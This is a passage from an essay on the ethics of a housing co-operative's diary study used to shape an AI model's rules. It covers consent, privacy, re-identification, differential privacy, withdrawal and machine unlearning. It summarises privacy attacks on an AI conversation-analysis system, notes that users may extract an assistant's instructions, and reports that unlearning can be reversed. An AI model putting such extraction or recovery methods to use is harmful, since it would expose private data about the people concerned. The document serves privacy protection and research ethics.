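Even a better consent form could not have prevented all of this, because no single donor can consent to a claim about everyone's ancestors. Many Indigenous nations now review research themselves. First Nations in Canada have set out principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP), under which a community governs data about itself. Canadian research ethics policy requires researchers to engage with an Indigenous community whose welfare their work is likely to affect, and still requires each participant's own consent.

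According to MESH's *Ethical principles for research involving human participants*, the WMA's 2024 declaration is the first to strongly encourage communities to help shape research. But a community's representatives cannot enrol anybody. Adults who can decide for themselves must freely agree to take part, whatever their leaders think.

The project also needs two separate permissions in a housing co-operative, one from the members' meeting and one from each member who takes part, even though a co-operative isn't a nation and has no comparable history of exploitation or right to self-government. The meeting can refuse the project or set conditions, such as seeing the results before anyone publishes them, but it cannot order any member to keep a diary.

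Leaders may use the power of refusal to protect themselves. A committee that leaks news about arrears, for example, has an obvious motive to vote down the diaries. All members should therefore vote by secret ballot. A refusal should not stop individuals from comparing their own words and conduct in private, though they couldn't present the result as the co-operative's values.

Suppose twenty-five members vote for the project and the other five don't want to be involved. The project can go ahead with the twenty-five, but they will still mention the other five in their diaries.

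## Privacy of participants, bystanders and the group

Suppose that one of the five members who declined to join the project is the woman on the fourth floor who is behind with her rent. She mentions this to a friend in her kitchen. The friend passes it on to someone upstairs and records the message in her own diary. The entry could then go before a members' meeting and later become part of the data a developer uses to train an assistant.

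### Control and context

The legal scholar Alan Westin described privacy in 1967 as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. The woman had that control in her kitchen, where she chose whom to tell. But the diary entry concerns both the friend who wrote it and the woman who owes the money, and Westin's definition doesn't settle which of them may decide who sees it.

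The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account, contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Under this account, whether a flow is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, what kind it is, who passes it on, who receives it, and the terms on which it is shared.

| Setting | Who passes it on | Who receives it | On what terms |
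|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | The woman | A friend | In confidence, for sympathy or advice |
| Meeting | The friend | Neighbours, including the committee that chases late rent | As a case to discuss |
| Training set | The researcher | A developer, and perhaps anyone who uses the model | As material for a product |

If someone says something in a friend's kitchen and the friend records it in her diary, sharing it at a community meeting breaks the terms on which it was said, even if the friend has agreed to share her diary and nobody means any harm. Including it in a training set is worse, because language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word.

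Contextual integrity has a weakness here, because the building's norms are what its members are arguing about. If they have always talked about each other's arrears, that custom might seem to permit the disclosure. Nissenbaum answers that established norms are only a starting point, and people can criticise them by asking how they affect people and whether they serve the purpose of the setting. A custom of telling others about a neighbour's arrears would do badly on this test, since it would stop people from confiding in their friends. Control still matters, because only the woman can release her friend from the confidence.

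### Ideals next to lapses

A member's ballot and diary can harm her more together than separately. The ballot contains little that could hurt her, and the diary might embarrass her, though most readers would just see someone who sometimes talks about her neighbours. But if she ranked honesty first and recorded three lies to her sister, a reader with both documents can call her a hypocrite and prove it in her own words. A former husband could use this in a custody dispute, and a salesman could use it to learn which ideals she cares about and when she gives way. The apparent gap between her values and her behaviour may also be a mistake, like the three misclassified messages, but someone who finds the record won't know that.

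Participants therefore need to know exactly who can see the paired record. Anthropic may combine interview answers with summaries of a person's usage. It tells participants that staff with a need to know can see their study data, and that its Trust and Safety team may review flagged sessions. The co-operative's list should be just as specific but much shorter, ideally naming only the researcher.

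The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. These cover health, sex life and sexual orientation, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, racial or ethnic origin, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Debts are not included, though many people would rather their neighbours knew about a minor health problem than about a debt.

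Data can also fall into a special category because of what they reveal indirectly. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes an EU Court of Justice ruling that publishing the name of someone's partner online can reveal their sexual orientation. According to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, the court held in a later case about Meta that it doesn't matter whether the organisation wanted the sensitive information or whether the information is accurate.

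Pairing can therefore turn two ordinary records into health data. A member may say that drinking less matters to her, and she may record two bottles of wine in her diary on each of four evenings. Neither record need refer to her health, but together they suggest a dependence on alcohol. The UK's test is narrower. Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data* explains that the regulator considers whether an organisation intends to draw such an inference or to treat people differently because of it. That would hardly help a researcher whose purpose is to compare the two records, and no inference is needed if a member names an illness in her diary.

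The stricter rules can apply to an entire diary. In its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB notes that a dataset mixing special-category and ordinary data counts as special-category throughout if an organisation can't process the parts separately. The co-operative should therefore have members write entries about health on separate pages. A diary that its author keeps private is probably exempt, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity.

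### People who appear in someone else's diary

Researchers who use photovoice, in which residents photograph their daily lives, have long had to consider bystanders. In 2001, Caroline Wang and Yanique Redwood-Jones published ethical guidelines based on a project in Flint, Michigan. They drew on American privacy law to identify four dangers: intruding on someone's private space, revealing embarrassing facts, showing a person in a false light and using their likeness for profit. Photographers ask people to sign a form before taking their picture, and the project has separate forms for the photographers.

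The co-operative has to worry most about embarrassing facts and false light, because a diary gives only its author's version. The woman may be behind with her rent because her bank made a mistake. Diarists can't easily get a signature before each entry, because they would have to ask, "May I write down that I told someone about your rent?" Hardly anyone would do this, and those who did would soon record only the messages they were proud of.

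Wearable cameras raise the same problem, since they take pictures automatically and the wearer can't ask everyone who walks past for consent. In 2013, Paul Kelly and colleagues set out an ethical framework for using them in health research. Under the framework, wearers tell the people they live with about the camera, can take it off or pause it, and can delete images before a researcher sees them. Researchers don't publish pictures that identify other people without those people's consent. These rules are sensible, but the wearer decides which images to delete, and she might leave in some that embarrass her neighbour after removing any that embarrass her.

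The diarist can't consent on her neighbour's behalf either. Mondaq reports that, after another EU ruling, information about a medicine purchase is health data even if the medicine is for someone else. An entry such as "took his heart tablets up to the second floor" is therefore health data about the man who lives there. To use it, the researcher needs a legal exemption other than consent, such as the one for scientific research.

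The co-operative can do much to protect residents' privacy without asking for signatures. The facilitator tells all thirty residents about the diaries in advance. Diarists write "a neighbour" and "an illness" instead of a name and a diagnosis, and mark whether the person had given permission. If someone asks to stay out of the diaries, diarists record only that a disclosure took place. The count of 24 then remains complete, but the group loses the details of some cases.

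The facilitator can also privately ask every resident how they want others to handle news about them. This gives bystanders a say in the assistant's rule without revealing who has been writing about them.

### Harm to the group

Suppose the researcher publishes the finding that 40% of messages in the building passed on private details. A family considering a vacant flat might go elsewhere, or a local newspaper might run a story about gossip in the building. Either would hurt the five residents who kept no diary, and even people who move in next year.

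Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot collected arguments for protecting groups in *Group Privacy* (2017). Much modern data analysis sorts people into types and treats them accordingly, often regardless of who they are as individuals. Floridi compares most people to sardines and argues that, because the net is meant for the whole shoal, protecting the individual requires protecting the group.

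Data protection law mostly protects individuals rather than groups. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that finds, in an anonymised set of old loans, that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and so predicts that a new applicant will default. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but the old loans can still count as anonymous because they never included him. Similarly, a developer could conclude from the co-operative's diaries that tenants overshare, and design every housing association's assistant accordingly. Tenants elsewhere would have no claim over the diaries.

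One can object that a group has no secrets apart from its members', and that group privacy would protect a committee that leaks news about arrears. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) counts "small-group disclosure", such as learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable local congregation, as a privacy harm, but not an unflattering finding about a large, anonymous population. A named building with thirty residents is clearly a small group in this sense, so the researcher should publish what she learned about diaries and rules without identifying the building.

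The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are more demanding. They are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. For the co-operative, collective benefit would mean the residents get a better assistant, not just a mention in a paper. Authority to control would let the members' meeting decide whether another landlord may use the cases. Responsibility would require the researcher to report back on how she used the data, and ethics would require her to also consider harm to future residents.

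### What a meeting can't keep secret

A researcher can promise not to repeat what members tell her, but she can't promise that nobody else in the room will. Suppose eighteen members attend a meeting, and each of the seventeen listeners has a 5% chance of repeating a story that one member tells. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them repeats it is 1 − 0.95^17, or about 58%. In a group of ten it is 37%. The 5% figure may be too low for a building where diaries recorded 24 disclosures in a fortnight.

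Members can agree not to repeat what they hear, and most will probably try to keep that agreement. But the facilitator should tell them plainly that confidentiality depends on everyone present, so that nobody reveals something they could not bear to have repeated outside the group.

Removing names protects privacy less than people expect. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers a person identifiable if someone can tell them apart from others in a given setting by means reasonably likely to be used. In its example, several people on a street are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one is doing both.

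The same thing can happen in the co-operative. The facilitator describes the person who wrote a message as a retired member on the second floor who has been in hospital this year. Of the thirty members, twelve are retired, six live on the second floor and five have been in hospital this year, so no single trait identifies the writer. But only two of the six people on the second floor are retired, and only one of those two has been in hospital, so the three traits together do identify the writer.

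This was fairly likely. If the three traits are unrelated, someone who has all of them will be the only such person in the building about three times in four. The floor and the hospital stay alone would single that person out about half the time. In a town of 3,000 with the same proportions, about 40 people would share all three traits.

Neighbours may not need the traits to identify a participant. The EDPB lists neighbours among the people who may have extra information that helps to identify someone. A message sent to the building's group chat is also still on everybody's phone, so the facilitator can hide its author from a stranger but not from the people who received it.

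Published vote totals can also reveal information about individuals. RadicalxChange's *Every statement and vote* lists, without names, every statement that participants voted on in its session on AI and faith. One person agreed that conscious AI has a right not to exist, and five disagreed. The table also gives the agreement rate in each of the two voting groups, 20% and 0%, which shows which group the lone supporter was in. This opinion is unlikely to cause its holder any harm, but the same detail could be harmful if the statement were about depression or debt. The statements also mention bystanders. One participant was sad that a friend spends more time talking to AI than to them, and the friend might well recognise the description.

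Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them. Under the EDPB's draft, cases without names might be anonymous for a developer in another city with no means of identifying anyone. They become personal data for that developer if it is reasonably likely to pass them to people who could identify someone, as it does when it puts the cases into an assistant for the same building. The EDPB also warns organisations not to call data "anonymous" while people are still identifiable, so the co-operative's forms should avoid the word.

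These rules are not settled. The draft was open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The Council of the EU also wants a new provision on when pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, count as personal data. Lewis Silkin says this would clarify the current definition of personal data without changing it. Critics think it would narrow that definition, and The Paypers reports that user IDs and similar codes would regularly fall outside the GDPR. A developer holding the diary of "Member 17" might then have far fewer legal duties to her.

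### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each diary stays on its author's phone | Participants and bystanders, if someone steals or demands the researcher's files | Nobody can check the comparison, and a partner who knows the passcode can still read it |
| Members submit only patterns, such as "three disclosures, two about illness" | The stories of bystanders and most details about the author | The group can't ask why a message seemed right at the time |
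| The facilitator combines messages from several authors into one case | Authors and bystanders during the discussion | The invented case may omit the detail that mattered, or describe something nobody would do |
| The researcher reports only on groups above a minimum size | People with rare traits | Rare cases disappear, including some of the most serious |
| The researcher adds random noise to published counts | Anyone whose presence a precise number might reveal | Accuracy, which suffers most in small groups |

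Minimum sizes are easy to get wrong. The co-operative sorted its 24 messages into 15 that arranged help, 6 that were gossip and 3 that had been misclassified. If the researcher withholds the last figure because it is under five, readers can work it out by subtracting the other two from 24. She would have to withhold the total as well, or merge the smallest row with another. The minimum should also apply to the number of people, not messages, since one person may have written all six pieces of gossip.

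If a report reveals that someone in the co-operative is being treated for alcoholism, a reader has only thirty people to consider, and setting a minimum group size can't change that. Anthropic points out that narrowing a finding to twenty people is much more worrying if it concerns the end of a relationship than if it concerns swimming.

The co-operative could combine several of these safeguards. Members would keep their diaries on their own phones and submit patterns. Willing members would privately tell the facilitator about a few messages, which she would turn into composite cases. The developer would use only these cases as examples in the assistant's instructions, because a user may be able to get the assistant to reveal its instructions.

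### Adding noise to the count of 24

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use it to summarise conversations with chatbots. In its simplest form it requires that, for every possible result,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. For a count, a computer can meet this requirement by adding a random whole number n, positive or negative, with probability

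P(n) = (1 − e^(−ε)) / (1 + e^(−ε)) × e^(−ε|n|)

With ε = 1, there is a 46% chance that n is 0 and the researcher publishes the true count of 24. If one of the disclosures had never happened, the true count would be 23, and the chance of publishing 24 would be 17%. The first chance is e^1, or about 2.72, times the second, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular message existed could therefore become at most 73% sure that it did after seeing the published number.

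This calculation protects a single message, but a member may have written several. To give the same level of protection to a member with up to four disclosures, the researcher has to replace ε with ε/4 when generating the noise. If a member has more than four, the researcher counts only four of them.

| What the noise protects | ε | Chance of publishing exactly 24 | Range of most published counts |
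|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 | 46% | 21 to 27 (97% of the time) |
| One message | 0.1 | 5% | −6 to 54 (95% of the time) |
| One member with up to four disclosures | 1 | 12% | 12 to 36 (96% of the time) |

The first row would be accurate enough for the co-operative, but it doesn't protect members' whole diaries, which are what they care about. If whole diaries were protected, the published rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. An error of 12 would not matter in a city whose residents had made 24,000 disclosures in 60,000 messages. The co-operative would do better to keep the exact count inside the building and publish no figure.

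Repeated publication weakens the guarantee because the values of ε add up. After two such counts at ε = 1, the neighbour could become 88% sure instead of 73%. Adding noise to the counts also does not protect the stories told at the meeting.

### Analysing conversations that researchers don't read

AI companies have built systems to study what people do with chatbots while keeping the conversations private. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic describes a pilot in which three outside teams each used one of these systems, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), to study roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude reads each conversation and answers the researchers' questions about it, such as what task the person is working on. The system groups similar answers, drops groups with too few people or conversations, and writes a short description of each remaining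 group. The researchers see only these descriptions and the counts.

Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the pilot's results. They identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a harder test by attacking their own copy of the system, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. The attacker could add conversations to the data and already knew the target's age, gender and five symptoms. When the copy used Claude models and the data included 1,000 other conversations, the attacker recovered the target's disease in 26% of cases. With 100,000 other conversations, this fell to 2%, or about two of the 100 targets,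 but the attacker was right every time it named a disease. These tests skipped the system's final automated privacy check, which the researchers examined separately and found unreliable.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but wildly impractical, because an outsider would not know a study's dates or questions in advance and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know more about a study, and that the Imperial College audit did not consider such attackers. Anthropic's defence would not work for the co-operative in any case, because its members know which fortnight the diaries cover, most of them contribute to the data, and there are only 60 messages.

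Liu and colleagues build differential privacy into the whole process so that privacy does not depend on an AI model's discretion. As they tightened this protection, the share of topics their summaries captured fell from 72% to 8%. Even in their strictest setting, the values of ε for the separate steps add up to 5, a far looser guarantee than the ε of 1 used for the count of 24. The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, and many people have hundreds.

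Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when the conversations are hidden. Claude also tends to find a fault in every conversation if the question assumes there is one. A tool that had to name a value–action gap in each of the co-operative's twenty-five diaries would probably name one for every diary, even where none existed. The question should therefore allow the answer "none", and each member should check the tool's answer against their own diary before anyone adds it to a total.

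## Withdrawing from a shared exercise

Suppose the member who told the whole staircase about the man's operation wants to leave the project. She has kept a diary, explained her messages to the researcher and spoken at the meeting, and one of her messages became an example in the assistant's rule. By "I want to withdraw", she could mean that she wants to

1. stop attending,
2. stop being recorded,
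3. have her existing records deleted, or
4. have her influence removed from the result.

A member who withdraws may want to end only part of her involvement. One who moves to another city can't attend any more but may be happy for the group to keep her diary. Another may want her diary destroyed and still expect a vote on a rule that covers messages about her. Her neighbours can still mention her in their diaries after she gives up her own, so the facilitator has to ask them to leave her out.

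Consent forms rarely make these distinctions. *The right to withdraw*, an article about medical research, describes Elisa Gordon's work on their wording. The forms always stated the right to withdraw, but often left out or blurred other important aspects of it.

### Why people may leave, and what they may take with them

Almost all codes of research ethics let participants leave without penalty, but philosophers have written surprisingly little about why. Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, reject two simple explanations. The first is that taking part is a favour, which people may stop doing whenever they like, but someone helping a friend carry a chest of drawers can't let go halfway down the stairs. The second is that people must keep consenting throughout, but a furniture maker can agree to deliver 500 beds by June or pay a penalty, and hardly anyone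 thinks he should be able to back out for free.

Schaefer and Wertheimer give five reasons for treating research differently from an ordinary contract. Researchers know more about the study than participants do. Participants can't predict how burdensome taking part will be. Researchers can prepare for withdrawals by recruiting extra people, while participants have no comparable way to limit their own risk. Research often involves people's bodies, which society protects more strictly than their property. Finally, the right to leave helps the public trust research.

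Only some of these reasons apply to the co-operative. The diaries don't involve anyone's body, and the researcher can't recruit a thirty-first member, so each departure harms her study more than it would a large trial. But the argument from uncertainty applies fully, because members can't know what the comparison will reveal until they have seen it. The right to stop is therefore still well founded, though fewer reasons support it.

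Some philosophers would let people waive part of the right to withdraw. Chwang (2008) argues that if people may waive it, they may also agree to a penalty for using it. Schaefer and Wertheimer leave this open for cases in which their own reasons for the right are weak. They imagine a trial in which patients get a treatment they badly want, then must fill in three questionnaires over a year, without which the study is worthless. The patients might reasonably agree to pay a deposit and get it back when they finish. According to CU Anschutz's *Should Participants in Clinical Trials Be Able to Withdraw from Passive Follow-Up?* (2021), Warren Capell, Matthew Wynia and their co-authors similarly argue that researchers can justify making passive follow-up mandatory if they tell participants in advance. The co-operative shouldn't copy the deposit, since a diary can turn out to be far more painful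 than a questionnaire.

Whether people can also take back data they have already given is a separate question. Schaefer and Wertheimer say their five reasons don't clearly extend to this, because it concerns control over information rather than the harm of continuing to take part. They suggest other possible grounds, including privacy. Privacy is a strong ground in a building where readers would recognise the author. It supports deleting whatever could identify her, but it doesn't obviously support removing her influence. If she persuaded two neighbours that sick people need visitors, they now hold that view for their own reasons, and she has no right to have it removed.

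But if she leaves because she invented some of her entries, or because the committee chair pressed her to join, the group should reconsider anything that relied on those entries, whether or not she asks.

### What European law requires

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. According to the EDPB, whatever a researcher lawfully did with the data before the withdrawal remains lawful. If she counted 24 disclosures in March and a member withdraws in May, the March count is still lawful. After the withdrawal, she must stop using that member's data and delete or anonymise them, unless she has another legal basis for keeping them.

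Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, with an exception for research that deletion would make impossible or seriously impair. The EDPB reads the exception narrowly and expects researchers to consider each request individually. They are more likely to be justified in refusing if they have few participants and each person's data matter a great deal, or if they are still tracking a trend over time.

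This is awkward for the co-operative because in a smaller group, the researcher has more reason to refuse a withdrawal, since each diary matters more, and members have more reason to ask for one, since they are easier to recognise. Researchers who expect to use the exception should tell people in advance. The co-operative's researcher would do better to promise not to use it, because few members will write honestly in a diary they might not get back.

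Under the GDPR, a member's rights also depend on the legal basis for processing her data. If a university relies on a public task instead of consent, she has no consent to withdraw. She can object, but the university may refuse if it needs the data for a task in the public interest.

In a pending case about another community's shared record, a man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register. The diocese crossed out his details but left them readable. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) summarises the non-binding opinion that an Advocate General of the EU's Court of Justice gave on 1 October. In her view, he may seek erasure, and the national court must decide whether the Church has compelling grounds to refuse. If the Church has none, it must obscure his identifying details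 but may keep the date and place of the baptism, provided that these no longer identify him. In a building of thirty people, a date and a staircase would often be enough to identify someone.

Articles 7(3) and 17 still applied unchanged in late November 2026, because the Council's talks with the Parliament on amending the GDPR had not begun. One proposed change could affect who may refuse a request for erasure. Wyber (2026) explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the Commission wants to define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* points out that this definition will determine which activities benefit from the law's flexibilities for research, one of which is the exception to erasure. The other change is the AI provision that noyb opposes. If developers no longer need consent, members will have no consent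 to withdraw. Their main recourse would then be the existing right to object, which the Council's text mentions, according to The Paypers.

### One diary entry through the six steps

How much the departing member can undo depends on how far her entry about the hospital message has travelled.

| Step | What exists by then | What the group can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State values | Her answers, included in the totals | It can remove them and count again |
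| 2. Record conduct | Her entry about the message | She can delete the entry, though the message stays on her neighbours' phones |
| 3. Compare | A note that the entry conflicts with her vote | The researcher can delete the note, but both of them still know what it said |
| 4. Explain | The researcher's notes on her reasons | The researcher can delete these too |
| 5. Deliberate | Her remarks, other people's replies and some changed minds | The facilitator can remove her words from the record, which damages the replies |
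| 6. Specify | An example in the rule, and perhaps a trained model | Members can replace the example and vote again, but a model is harder to change |

The early deletions require somebody to know which entries belong to the withdrawing member. If the facilitator removes every name and destroys the list that links members to entries, she protects the members' privacy but can no longer find one person's contribution. If she keeps the list, someone might steal it or demand to see it. She could keep it until a fixed date and then destroy it, but members would need to know the date. Nobody can remove the withdrawing member's vote from the secret ballot that approved the rule, because nobody knows which vote was hers.

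Most of the irreversible effects occur in step 5. Suppose the member told the meeting that she had once come home from hospital herself and seen nobody for three days. The man on the second floor answered, "I'd have wanted that too, but you could have left out the operation." Two members who had wanted a strict rule then changed their minds. If the facilitator deletes only the member's words, a later reader won't know what the man wanted, but deleting his reply as well would remove the contribution of someone who never asked to leave.

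Sim and Waterfield, who examined the ethics of focus groups in 2019, find it less straightforward to revoke consent in a group than in a one-to-one interview. Guidance from the UK Statistics Authority warns that people who leave may expect their data to go with them, although the analysis may depend on how participants responded to each other. Aotearoa Research Ethics' *Withdrawal of Data* says that researchers often give interviewees a period in which to withdraw their data, but that nobody can withdraw data from a focus group once the recording has started.

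That is too strict for the co-operative. The facilitator could replace the woman's story with "a member described needing help after an illness". This would remove most of the detail, and the man's reply would still make sense. Everyone who attended would still remember who said it. She should hear this before she speaks, while she can still decide not to tell the story.

Leaving during the meeting is hard too. The UK Statistics Authority notes that people may find it embarrassing and feel they have to justify themselves. Schaefer and Wertheimer see nothing wrong in principle with asking people why they are leaving, but warn that a researcher's attempts to persuade someone to stay can turn into bullying. The facilitator should let members withdraw by private message and should not ask for a reason.

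### What happens to the count when two members leave

Suppose one reason given in the note on the illness rule is that most recorded disclosures arranged help. This was true of 15 of the 24. The departing member wrote four of those 15, and a second member, who leaves a month later, wrote another four.

| | Arranged help | Gossip | Misclassified | All | Share that arranged help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
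| At the meeting | 15 | 6 | 3 | 24 | 62.5% |
| After the first departure | 11 | 6 | 3 | 20 | 55% |
| After the second departure | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 43.75% |

The rule no longer has a majority behind it, although nobody in the building has changed their behaviour or their mind. The nine other disclosures stay in the record, so deleting the sixth helpful one leaves a tie of nine to nine.

Departures can also raise the figure. If the members who wrote the six gossip messages had left instead, 15 of the remaining 18 disclosures (83%) would have been ones that arranged help. Members who gossiped have the most reason to leave, so recalculating after each departure will tend to make the group look better than it was.

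The result also depends on whether the three misclassified messages are counted. Without them, the shares are 15 of 21 (71%), 11 of 17 (65%) and 7 of 13 (54%), so there is still a majority after both departures.

A reason that depends on how one treats three messages was weak to begin with. Two people wrote more than half of the messages that arranged help, so the original 62.5% was also weaker evidence about the building than it seemed. Members said at the meeting that people who come home from hospital need help and some can't ask for it. This is a better reason for the illness exception, and it holds whoever leaves.

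Updating the count also exposes the people who leave. If the co-operative publishes the first two rows, a neighbour who knows who left can subtract one from the other and learn that her diary contained exactly four disclosures, all of which arranged help. This reflects well on her, but if she had written four of the gossip messages, the published number would have fallen from six to two, and leaving would have revealed what she wanted to hide.

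Waiting until both members have left helps only a little. The totals then differ by eight, but each member can subtract her own four to find the other's. Random noise could hide the difference, but in a group this small it would also make the count almost useless.

### Removing a diary from a trained model

The co-operative put its rule in writing, but a developer with more data might train a model on the diaries. A language model stores what it learns in numbers called weights, and each piece of training text slightly changes many of them, so there is no single place to delete one member's diary from. Velli notes in a commentary on the EU rules that erasing data a model has learned from may be technically complex.

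The most reliable method is to delete the diary and retrain the model. This is cheap if the developer only gave an existing model a short round of extra training on the diaries, because only that round has to be repeated. If the diaries went into the original training of a large general model, repeating it could cost many millions of dollars, so a company is very unlikely to do it for one person.

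Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to prepare for deletions. The developer splits the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by a vote. With twenty-five diaries in five shards, one member's departure means retraining only one of the five models. The developer also saves copies during training, so if the departing member's diary was the fourth of five in its shard, training can resume from the copy saved after the third. In their tests, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast for one of house-number photographs. However, each model learns from less data, and five diaries would teach it very little.

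Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. A common version partly reverses the training by minimising

−L(forget) + λ × L(keep)

Here L measures how badly the model predicts a text. The first term makes the model worse at predicting the departing member's diary, the second keeps it good at everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. A model that predicts her diary badly may still retain some of what it learned from it, and tests published in 2025 show how much can remain.

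In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues took models that had undergone unlearning and compressed them by storing their weights less precisely, as developers routinely do to save memory. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten, and this rose to 83% after compression to four bits per weight. Such methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding can undo the change.

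In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten material by training models a little further on loosely related text. For example, a model trained on general facts about the Harry Potter books could then reproduce passages from them word for word. Rongzhe Wei and colleagues found that standard tests underestimate the risk to people whose data are unusual. In most of their comparisons, minority groups had at least 20% more privacy leakage. Unlearning may work worst for a member with an unusual diary, who may also have the most reason to leave.

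Even full retraining may not be enough if other people's records overlap with hers. Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues removed passages from the training data, retrained models from scratch and found that the models could still complete some of the passages. One reason was that near-copies remained in the data. In the co-operative, several diaries might mention the same operation.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data by querying it, is insignificant. The GDPR does not apply to running a model that meets this test, so it would give a departing member no claim against the model's continued use. If the model still holds her data, running it would seem to require a legal basis other than the consent she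 has withdrawn.

Regulators have stronger powers over a developer who used the diaries unlawfully, for example without valid consent. They can order the developer to erase the affected data or, where that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. They may consider whether retraining would solve the problem and how serious the risks are. A member who gave valid consent and later changed her mind is in a weaker position, because the original training was lawful. The Opinion lists unlearning among the extra measures developers can offer, and is rightly cautious in describing techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data.

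A developer can avoid much of this by putting what the model learns from the diaries into an adapter, a small set of additional weights attached to a general model. The developer can then retrain or delete the adapter without changing the general model. But if the new training examples follow a rule that the departing member helped to shape, the retrained adapter will still reflect her influence.

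A written rule is much easier to revise. When a member withdraws, the others can see which example came from her message and replace it with an invented one that makes the same point. The developer then reruns the test messages. If members decide that the exception for illness was a mistake, they can see which sentence to delete.

### Four policies on withdrawal

The co-operative can combine several policies, but members need to know about each of them before they write their first entry.

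| Policy | What members need to know at the start |
|---|---|
| A deadline before the researcher combines the data | The date, and what nobody will be able to separate afterwards |
| Deletion without recalculation | That the group will delete their diaries but keep the totals |
| A right to reopen the rule | Who can ask for a review, when it takes place, and that the rule may survive it |
| Exit of the whole community | How many votes it takes, what the developer must delete, and which copies may remain |

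A deadline for withdrawing lets the group know which material it can rely on. It should fall after members have reviewed their own mismatches and before the facilitator prepares cases for the meeting, because deletion works badly once that preparation begins. But a member may not regret taking part until she hears her neighbours discuss her message. A deadline also can't cancel the legal right to withdraw consent. It can only mark the point at which the remaining material no longer identifies anyone, and in this building the facilitator can rarely be sure of that.

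In deletion without recalculation, the researcher destroys the diary but leaves the total at 24. This prevents neighbours from working out what the missing diary contained, and the total still accurately describes what members recorded that fortnight. However, nobody can check the total against the diaries any longer. Some people will also dislike remaining in a statistic they have renounced, although a total that never leaves the building can do them little harm.

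Deletion does not remove a member's influence on the rule, but the right to reopen the rule addresses that influence. A member who has left the exercise should keep this right, because the assistant will still handle messages about her. If each request forced an immediate vote, one determined person could wear the others down, so the group could consider requests at its six-monthly review unless the rule is causing harm. At the review, members should ask whether the reasons for the rule still hold and test it on new cases, without recalculating the old percentages.

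The best arrangement for the co-operative is deletion without recalculation, together with the right to reopen the rule. The deadline is useful mainly as a reminder to members to decide before the meeting.

The whole community may want to leave, perhaps because the developer has sold the assistant to a company that members distrust. In some ways this is simpler than one person leaving, since nobody who stays depends on the data. The developer can delete the rule, the cases and any adapter trained for the building. If the developer trained one model on the records of twenty housing associations, it faces the same difficulty as with a single diary, which is a good reason to keep each community's training separate from the start. Copies outside the developer's control are harder to recover. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) describes a similar problem with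 donated cells, which laboratories can multiply indefinitely, send around the world and turn into other products. If another housing association has adopted the rule, the co-operative can ask it to remove the examples but can hardly make its members forget the idea.

A simple majority should be enough to end the project. Members needed twenty votes out of thirty to approve the rule, and if they also needed twenty to end the project, eleven supporters could keep the other nineteen in. Members who wanted to carry on could still use an assistant for their own messages, with a rule based on their own diaries.
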